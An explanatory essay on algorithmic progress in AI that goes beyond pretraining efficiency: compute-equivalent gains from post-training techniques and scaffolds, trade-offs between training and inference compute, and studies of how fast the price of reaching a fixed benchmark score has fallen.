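# Post-training enhancements and falling inference prices as forms of algorithmic progress

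## Efficiency gains that pretraining measures miss

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is a reduction in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, not counting better hardware. Researchers usually measure it in training, by asking how much less computation a newer method needs to produce a model that reaches a given test score. This mostly misses two large gains, one from techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training and the other from the falling cost of running the finished model.

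### Training a model and running it

A language model is a program built around a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. For OpenAI's models, a token averages about 0.75 words, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use* by the research group Epoch AI. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of data, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. This work is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that if everyone on Earth did one such calculation every second, training a frontier model would take about 400 million years.

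A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after pretraining. Fine-tuning, for instance, continues training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Other enhancements leave the parameters unchanged. A developer can prompt the model to reason step by step, connect it to a search engine, or have it write several answers and keep the best. A developer can also build scaffolding, which is a program around the model that organises its steps, memory, tools and calls to copies of itself.

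Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The model generates its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. Developers pay for pretraining once per model, but inference costs grow with every question users ask. "Performance" here nearly always means a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. Developers can tune a model to a benchmark, so a model with a higher score is not always better at other work.

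### Forty-four times less training

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the fixed-performance idea to image recognition. Their benchmark was the score of AlexNet, an influential 2012 network whose top five predictions included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard dataset. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each one used to match that score. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary released with the paper, compared this with Moore's Law, the long-run trend in cheaper hardware, which would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same years.

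The 44-fold gain depends on how long AlexNet was trained. Its original training ran for 90 passes through the data, but it had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there.

They measured training computation because they cared more about which systems people could build than about the computation needed to run them. They also left out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from using chips more fully. A quick check of the computation needed to run models showed a similar pace of improvement. After five years, ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times less computation per image, a halving every 15 months. This suggests that training gains are a reasonable guide to running gains for image classifiers, which do one pass per picture. There is much less reason to expect the two to track each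 other for language models, which may spend ten tokens on a question or ten thousand.

Later work has applied the training measure to language models, with wide error bars. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* collects estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and gives a best guess of around tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. According to the essay, much of the gain comes from better training data, so "algorithmic" is a loose term for it. The essay adds that no existing estimate fully captures post-training, because companies publish too little about how much computation they use for it.

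That omission matters because enhancements can take very little compute to add. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reviews techniques whose one-time compute was always under 10% of pretraining compute and often under 0.1%. An observer who counts pretraining FLOP therefore learns almost nothing about whether a developer has applied them. To compare such improvements with added training compute, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. Some enhancements also multiply the compute needed for each use, by up to about 100 times, and pretraining measures miss that increase too.

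### What an answer costs

For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, meaning a parameter that it uses for that token. Hence the standard approximation:

FLOP per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model with open weights, so anyone with the hardware can download and run it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 37 billion × 1,000, or 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP.

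| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 7.4 × 10¹³ |
| Qwen2.5 72B (dense) | 72 billion | 72 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Hypothetical dense model | 671 billion | 671 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

Algorithmic progress means a saving in compute at equal performance. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives an 18-fold saving from DeepSeek-V3's architecture, but that figure compares it with a dense model of the same total size. The dense models that DeepSeek tested against are a better guide. DeepSeek-V3's base version beat both Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, with about half the FLOP per token of Qwen and an eleventh of Llama's. The saving at equal performance could therefore be anywhere from twofold to more than tenfold,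 depending on the comparison model, and these models also differed in training data and method.

The approximation leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, whose cost grows with the square of the text's length. It also leaves out the time that chips spend moving data. To get from FLOP to money, three more things come in:

Price per token ≈ (2 × active parameters ÷ FLOP per second achieved) × cost of a chip-second × markup

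A chip's utilisation is the share of its rated speed that it actually delivers. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) explains why it is often low. To generate a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory as well as do the arithmetic. One reading can serve many users' requests, so providers process requests in batches. For a dense model with 16-bit parameters on a single Nvidia H100 chip, Erdil's formula gives an ideal batch size of about 300 requests. Smaller batches leave the chip idle while it reads from memory, and larger ones make each user wait longer without saving the provider money.

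DeepSeek-V3 uses an eleventh as many FLOP per token as Llama 3.1 405B, but Erdil estimates that it costs only about a sixth less to run, at $1.10 per million tokens compared with $1.31. These estimates include the delays between chips and assume a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The arithmetic alone for DeepSeek-V3 would cost about 6 cents per million tokens at the sustained 16-bit speed that Erdil assumes. The saving in dollars is smaller partly because the tokens in a large batch use different experts, so the chips end up reading nearly all 671 billion parameters anyway. It is also smaller because the provider uses some of the efficiency gain to generate tokens faster. Erdil assumes customers who pay heavily for fast answers, and in this calculation DeepSeek-V3 produces tokens almost twice as fast as Llama.

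Markup depends on competition. Erdil finds that providers charged less than twice the rental cost of the chips for two open-weight Llama 3 models that many companies were selling in 2024. Markups on proprietary models are harder to estimate. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek's R1 appeared at $0.55, and Du sees the gap as a sign of market power. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not published o1's size, so some of the gap may be a real difference in running cost.

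### Which term each technique changes

Distillation trains a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, which cuts the number of active parameters. According to Epoch AI, the early distilled model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took only 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. That figure doesn't include training the teacher, which has to be done first.

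Developers can get the same result without a teacher by training a small model for longer. For any training budget, there is a mix of model size and data that gives the best performance, known as Chinchilla-optimal after the 2022 work that estimated it. A smaller model trained on more data performs somewhat worse for the same training budget but is cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that models' size relative to the Chinchilla optimum has been falling to about 0.58 times its previous value each year, which means it halves roughly every 15 months.

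Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16. This leaves the FLOP count unchanged but lowers the cost of each FLOP, because the chip has half as much data to read and an H100 performs 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit rate. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This saves trips to memory but adds arithmetic, so it looks slightly less efficient when measured in FLOP. Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B can run twice as fast at the same cost per token if it accepts 80% of the drafted tokens.

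Shorter answers reduce the last term, the number of tokens. The clearest test is *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) by DatologyAI, whose business is curating training data and which so has a stake in the result. The paper compares small models that answer questions about images. DatologyAI's 4-billion-parameter model, trained on concise and correct examples, wrote about 30 tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model of the same size, wrote 1,284. Their accuracy was 69.1% and 70.4%, respectively, and DatologyAI's model used 35 times less computation per correct answer. Long reasoning still did better in four of eight task groups among 2-billion-parameter models and in one of eight among 4-billion-parameter models.

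The general trend, however, is toward longer answers. Average answer length is growing about 2.2-fold a year in ordinary models and fivefold in reasoning models, according to Epoch AI data cited by DatologyAI. Benchmark cost, the total price of running a model through a test, can therefore rise even when the price per token falls.

### Paying in advance

How much a developer should care about running costs depends on volume. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Du's figure, roughly the compute needed to generate 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the company's traffic in 2026 at 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. A model like DeepSeek-V3 serving that traffic would use as much compute in about ten hours as its whole training run did.

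At such volumes, it makes sense to use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated this tradeoff, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table. Training a small model for longer can reduce inference compute by up to 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five) in exchange for 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute (a factor of about 16). Pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, reduces inference compute by about the same factor as it increases training compute. Overall, reducing inference compute by one order of magnitude takes between one and two orders of magnitude more training compute.

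Developers can also do the reverse and use more inference compute in place of training compute. This substitution works best on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as coding tasks with automatic tests. On these problems, a developer can generate huge numbers of attempts, and six orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace three orders of magnitude of training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla repeated the exercise on recent models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, although a ratio of 14 is closer to 1.2. The difference in computation is probably smaller, since models with less training tend to have fewer parameters and so use less computation per token.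 Using more tokens makes up for less training only up to a point, after which scores rise only with more training.

Epoch AI argues that, within those limits, a developer should use similar amounts of computation for training and inference. For example, a developer might use 1 unit for training and 100 for inference. If using ten times as much for training let it use a tenth as much for inference at the same quality, it could use 10 units for each and cut its total from 101 units to 20.

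A fall in running costs is hard to interpret. Suppose a new small model matches last year's best score at a tenth of the cost per answer. Its developer may have found a better method, which would be algorithmic progress. Or it may have used a known method with 50 times as much training compute, spending more on training to make each answer cheaper. Customers see the same price either way. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model, which companies often don't disclose.

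## Gains from post-training techniques, estimated from published experiments

Researchers who publish a new enhancement usually test it on models of known size. For Epoch AI's review of post-training enhancements, Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas (2023) ran no experiments of their own. They collected published scores from such tests for more than a dozen techniques and estimated a compute-equivalent gain for most of them.

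They sort the techniques into five kinds: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning.

### From benchmark points to training compute

The calculation of a compute-equivalent gain has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score q of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
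3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach q.
4. Divide: CEG = C′ ÷ C.

Step 3 is the hard one because it usually concerns a model that nobody has trained. Sometimes a small model with the enhancement beats a larger model without it, and the ratio of their training compute is then a lower bound on the CEG. For example, Toolformer fine-tuned a model of under 7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The base model took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took 3.1 × 10²³. The fine-tuned model outscored GPT-3 on factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, so the enhancement's CEG on those tests is at least 20.

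Where no such pair exists, Davidson and colleagues assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They use this for process supervision, a way of training a verifier, which is a model that rates candidate solutions. An ordinary verifier learns from whether the final answer is right. Under process supervision, it learns from people's marks on every step of the reasoning. The change added about 8 points on a maths benchmark. With the ordinary verifier, a model that had about 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 20 points higher (72% instead of 52%). Eight points is 8/20 of that improvement, so:

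CEG ≈ 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The extra fine-tuning took about 0.001% of pretraining compute, but people also had to mark 800,000 steps. Even at five seconds a step, that is over 1,100 hours of labour, which the CEG method doesn't count.

| Technique | What it does | CEG | One-time cost (share of pretraining compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Uses a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
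| Chain of thought | Reasons step by step before answering | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS | Searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on short programming tasks | None | 80 |
| Verification | Picks the best-rated of 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| Orca | Learns from larger models' explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Learns from human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1 |

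Most of the techniques in the survey had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. InstructGPT's CEG of 3,900 is an outlier for two reasons. It measures how often people prefer the model's answers, which is what the training optimised. It is also the product of two gains, 30 from demonstrations and 130 from preferences, and multiplying them assumes that the first would be as large in a much bigger model.

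### How far to trust the numbers

The straight-line method is unreliable when extra training barely helps, because its estimate becomes very sensitive to the size of that small gain. If multiplying compute by k adds d points, an enhancement that adds g points has a CEG of k^(g/d). In the process-supervision case, if 200 times the compute had added 5 points instead of 20, the same 8-point improvement would have a CEG of about 4,800.

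Minerva is a version of the PaLM language model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the fit gives a CEG of 1,700 for fine-tuning alone. Adding majority voting, where the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer, raises this to 1,200,000. On GSM8k, an easier maths test, the two techniques together have a CEG of 6. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. A direct comparison gives a safer estimate. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH, which puts the CEG of fine-tuning above 67.

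The definition also assumes that every model has the best mix of size and data for its training budget, but many models in the survey did not. All the PaLM models were trained on 780 billion tokens, which was too little for the largest one. This made extra compute look less useful than it is, and so made chain-of-thought prompting look better. Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with a newer family of models that probably had a better balance. The CEG fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the method gave no meaningful estimate. Part of the fall is because the newer tests involved less maths and symbolic reasoning, but it is still a big drop for one of the best-known enhancements. Several other estimates in the survey rely on GPT-3 models, which were also trained on the same number of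 tokens at every size.

Gains depend heavily on the task and the model's size. Toolformer showed no significant improvement at translation, even though it had a translation tool. Small versions of it struggled to learn to use tools at all, and chain of thought usually helps large models more than small ones. Researchers may also pick tests that suit their technique, and they have more reason to publish a comparison with a larger model when their own model does better.

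The CEG is meaningless for many scaffolds, because a language model without a scaffold can't play Minecraft or operate laboratory equipment, however much pretraining it gets. The survey therefore has few estimates for scaffolding. It also has little evidence on how enhancements combine, because few papers report results for each technique alone and for all of them together. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns, so that two enhancements with CEGs of 10 would have a combined CEG much lower than 100 on the same task.

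The survey acknowledges that its individual estimates are noisy but argues that together they are informative, and that they show enhancements can cheaply match the benefit of 10 to 100 times more pretraining. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct for undertrained baselines and favourable tests, which both inflate the estimates. On the other hand, many of the figures are lower bounds, so they may understate the gains. The survey is good evidence that cheap techniques can bring large gains on suitable tasks, but weak evidence about the size of a typical gain.

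### When the saving runs out

Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) counts only training compute, so an enhancement with a high CEG can still increase the total compute used for training and inference. With verification, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion on maths problems, but it generated and rated 100 solutions to each problem, which took about 200 times as much compute per answer.

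Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and both models trained on 300 billion tokens. That gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for the large model and 0.11 × 10²³ for the small one, a saving of 3.0 × 10²³. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the running costs are:

- Small model with verification: 2 × 6 billion × 200 = 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP per token of the final answer
- Large model: 2 × 175 billion = 0.35 × 10¹² FLOP per token

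The small model therefore uses an extra 2.05 × 10¹² FLOP per token, which cancels the saving after about 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens, or roughly 740 million answers at 200 tokens each. A researcher who needs ten thousand answers would keep almost all of it, while a service with Google's 2026 traffic would use it up in about two minutes.

A smaller model with an enhancement is cheaper to run than a larger model trained on the same number of tokens only if the enhancement multiplies its running cost by less than the ratio of their sizes. Verification falls far short of this, since it multiplies the cost by 200 and the size ratio is about 29. Chain of thought roughly breaks even, because it makes answers up to 10 times as expensive and lets a 62-billion-parameter PaLM match one about 9 times its size. Toolformer reduces both training and running costs, since its fine-tuning leaves the cost of inference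 roughly unchanged.

### Reasoning training

Reasoning training is the most important enhancement since the survey. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of step-by-step reasoning, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to improve its reasoning. OpenAI introduced the approach with o1 in 2024.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from reasoning training. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to pretraining compute and benchmark scores within a family of models. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute would match a reasoning model's score, and divided this by the compute of the model's counterpart without reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, o1 had a CEG of about 9 relative to GPT-4o. Across OpenAI and Anthropic models and three maths and science benchmarks, the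 estimates mostly fell between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10.

Part of this gain comes from writing longer answers. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. Users pay for the extra tokens with every answer, as they do for verification.

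The estimate depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from. Epoch AI assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and that OpenAI built o3 from GPT-4o, though it may have used GPT-4.1. The gains also vary by task. Reasoning models did much better at competition maths, for example, but barely better at writing fiction or working out where a photo was taken. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI suspects training works best where answers are easy to check.

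The one-time compute requirement may not stay low either. Epoch AI thinks that reasoning training added less than 20% to the training compute of these early models. By September 2025, however, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Once post-training takes a large share of training compute, a technique's CEG has to be weighed against that compute as well as the compute needed to run it.

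### Scaffolds in controlled tests

Several studies from 2026 hold the model fixed and change only the scaffold. They report differences in score instead of CEGs, which avoids the problem of tasks that a model can't do without a scaffold.

The largest difference between general-purpose scaffolds comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested three scaffolds with five models. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. It solved 84% with a scaffold that gave planning, acting and reviewing to separate copies of the model. These figures exclude runs that hit a software fault. Counting those runs as failures cuts the largest gap between scaffolds to 14 points. ReAct also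 had slightly different tools, so the structure of the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

On the harder tasks, Opus had the largest gap within the Claude family, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The more structured scaffolds also used fewer output tokens, about 3,000 per attempt compared with ReAct's 4,800, so better scaffolding doesn't have to multiply running costs as LATS does.

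Commercial scaffolds have not consistently outperformed simpler ones. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared the two products with METR's simpler default scaffolds. It measured time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Code beat the ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of resamples of the results with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference is statistically significant. By contrast, *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports notable improvements from Claude Code and Codex over a minimal scaffold that runs one command at a time. The commercial scaffolds made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls.

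The weaker baseline may explain the disagreement. Starace cites an earlier result with a similar contrast, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with little effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% with much more. Among reasonably good scaffolds, the choice may affect token use more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

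Scaffolds written for a particular test can do much more. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds to help the smaller GPT-5.4-mini with four benchmarks about what people in a story believe or want. The stronger models could practise on 5% of the questions. The best scaffold raised the average score from 49% to 91%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary code that took over steps the small model did unreliably, and on one benchmark the answers followed from rules that the code could apply. This is an inexpensive way to pass on a strong model's understanding of a task, but the code would probably be of little use for other tasks.

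### Catching up with less training

Another approach tracks how much training compute developers need to reach a given score, rather than measuring individual techniques. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a trend through the models that set a new low for training compute. The required compute fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the levels, and 16-fold at the median.

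The average is sensitive to which models are included. Critics pointed to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers used a lot of compute for the performance they got. Removing both lowers the average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold. Rates for individual score levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that a few models can change the result substantially. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

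These figures measure how quickly followers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. Followers can distil the leader's model, and their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train that model. The analysis deliberately includes distilled models because developers normally use existing models to train new ones. Including them makes sense for estimating who can afford a capability, but it overstates how fast the underlying methods improve.

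Higher inference costs also offset some of the saving in training compute, because the analysis scores reasoning models at their highest effort. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, surpassed Qwen2.5 72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute. It costs about as much per token but generates far more tokens, so it is more expensive to run.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a much lower estimate for learning algorithms alone, probably under tenfold in total since 2018, excluding the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the tuning of its settings. It attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, including data from distillation, and treats reasoning and tool use as changes that efficiency figures can't really capture. One of its examples is nanochat, a small model that matches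 OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall. The essay suggests a rough split of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. The split is a guess, but it shows how a large fall in training cost can be compatible with modest progress in algorithms.

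### Forecasting future enhancements

Davidson and colleagues expect further gains and suggest that safety rules leave a margin for them. They think some techniques, such as majority voting, may provide one-time gains, since there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. They see more room for improvement in tools, fine-tuning data and agent scaffolds.

Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, extended the survey to estimate how quickly the CEG of enhancements grows. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the existing data are insufficient. They want experiments on how well enhancements combine, and tests that measure dangerous capabilities directly instead of averaging across tasks.

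*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly measured one scaffold's progress over time. It tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding scaffold, with the same model on the same 50 software tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small gain, but a forecast of steady improvement from scaffolding would have been wrong in this case.

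## The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Market prices are another way to measure progress, and they capture improvements that companies never publish. But they also reflect cheaper chips and changing profit margins, so inferring better algorithms from falling prices requires several assumptions.

### Thirteen-fold a year

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the most recent estimate. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall.

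How fast the cost of matching a given score falls depends on the subject and, much more, on how long ago a model first reached that score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report falls of 39–43% a quarter for games (7- to 10-fold a year) and 50–52% for maths (16- to 19-fold). Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. One explanation they offer is that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking markup.

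In the main example, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall, or roughly 80-fold a year. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

Roodman and Bye consider their figures reasonably representative but not exact. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. A steady subsidy would lower prices without changing how fast they fall, so subsidies would affect the trend only if they have grown.

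### The price of matching GPT-4

In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published an earlier study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. It used the price per token and left out reasoning models, because their long answers make that price misleading. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a score that set a record when a model first reached it.
2. Go through later models in order of release. Keep each one that scores at least as high and costs less than every earlier model that did.
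3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of price over time. The slope gives the yearly fall.

Across six benchmarks and many score levels, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, 33%, shows how the method works:

| Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Date | List price per million tokens | Fitted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
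| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The period is 1.75 years, so the two sets of prices give:

- Fitted: (53.03 ÷ 0.08)^(1/1.75) ≈ 40-fold a year
- List: (37.50 ÷ 0.12)^(1/1.75) ≈ 26-fold a year

The fitted line gives the higher rate because it starts above the real price and ends below it. It also smooths over a very uneven fall. The list price dropped 12-fold in one week when Claude 3 Haiku came out, then hardly moved from May to December 2024. Haiku only just matched GPT-4's score, and two evaluations of the same model on this test typically differ by about 3 points, so the match could be noise. But leaving Haiku out would delay the big drop by only two months, until Gemini 1.5 Flash came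 out.

The highest rates come from short periods. The 900-fold figure is for GPT-4o's score on the same test and is based on four models released over seven months. The list price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, about 60-fold, and the 900-fold figure extends that pace to a full year. The 9-fold figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a coding test and covers 18 months. This fits Roodman and Bye's finding that the price of a new capability falls fastest at first.

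Some of the price falls involved no new model, as when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20 per million tokens in September 2022. Since the model was the same, the cut could have come from cheaper hardware, better serving software or a lower markup, but not from better training.

### A slower estimate from benchmark costs

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, find a fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year. They matched archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a test, which gives the benchmark cost. They then fitted:

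log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

Here logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to change. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for a given score. The main sample is the price-performance frontier, which includes a model only if no earlier model beats it on both score and cost.

| Yearly fall in benchmark cost (90% interval) | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style maths | SWE-bench Verified (coding) |
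|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, all models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) |
| Frontier, open-weight only | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | Too little data |
| All models | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) | Too little data |

The coding data don't rule out a rise in cost. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the fit treats each price change as a separate observation, although observations of the same model are not independent.

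Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimate is lower than Cottier's, one of which is that they count the tokens each model uses. This probably explains part of the gap, since their data include reasoning models. But when Cottier and colleagues checked benchmark costs for six of their own trends, the costs fell about as quickly as prices per token. Counting tokens made at most a twofold difference (200-fold a year compared with 400-fold) for the older, non-reasoning models.

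They also suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the first years of the technology, before their data begin. Cottier and colleagues instead found that prices fell faster later. When they removed all models from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, and rates rose even for scores that models had reached earlier. A slowdown after early 2025, when Cottier's data end, would fit both studies better.

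The third reason is that Gundlach and colleagues have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, which should make their estimate steadier, though it's not obvious why it would make it lower. A difference in method may matter more. Cottier and colleagues start each trend with the model that set the record, when the capability is new and expensive, while Gundlach and colleagues fit a single slope to models of every quality. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond data by score instead, they find that prices fell 1.7-fold a year in the lowest-scoring group and 31-fold in the highest.

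Other estimates vary just as widely. Erol and colleagues (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another. In 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm a16z found that the price of reaching a low score on a general-knowledge test had fallen 1,000-fold over three years, or tenfold a year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, put the fall over the year to August 2026 at about 30-fold.

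### The average price of capability

These studies mostly track the cheapest model at each performance level, but many customers buy other models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how list prices as a whole have changed. It combines scores from 64 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, then uses a regression to estimate how the price per token changed at constant capability. This is a hedonic index, which economists have long used for computers.

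From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from better models going on sale. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

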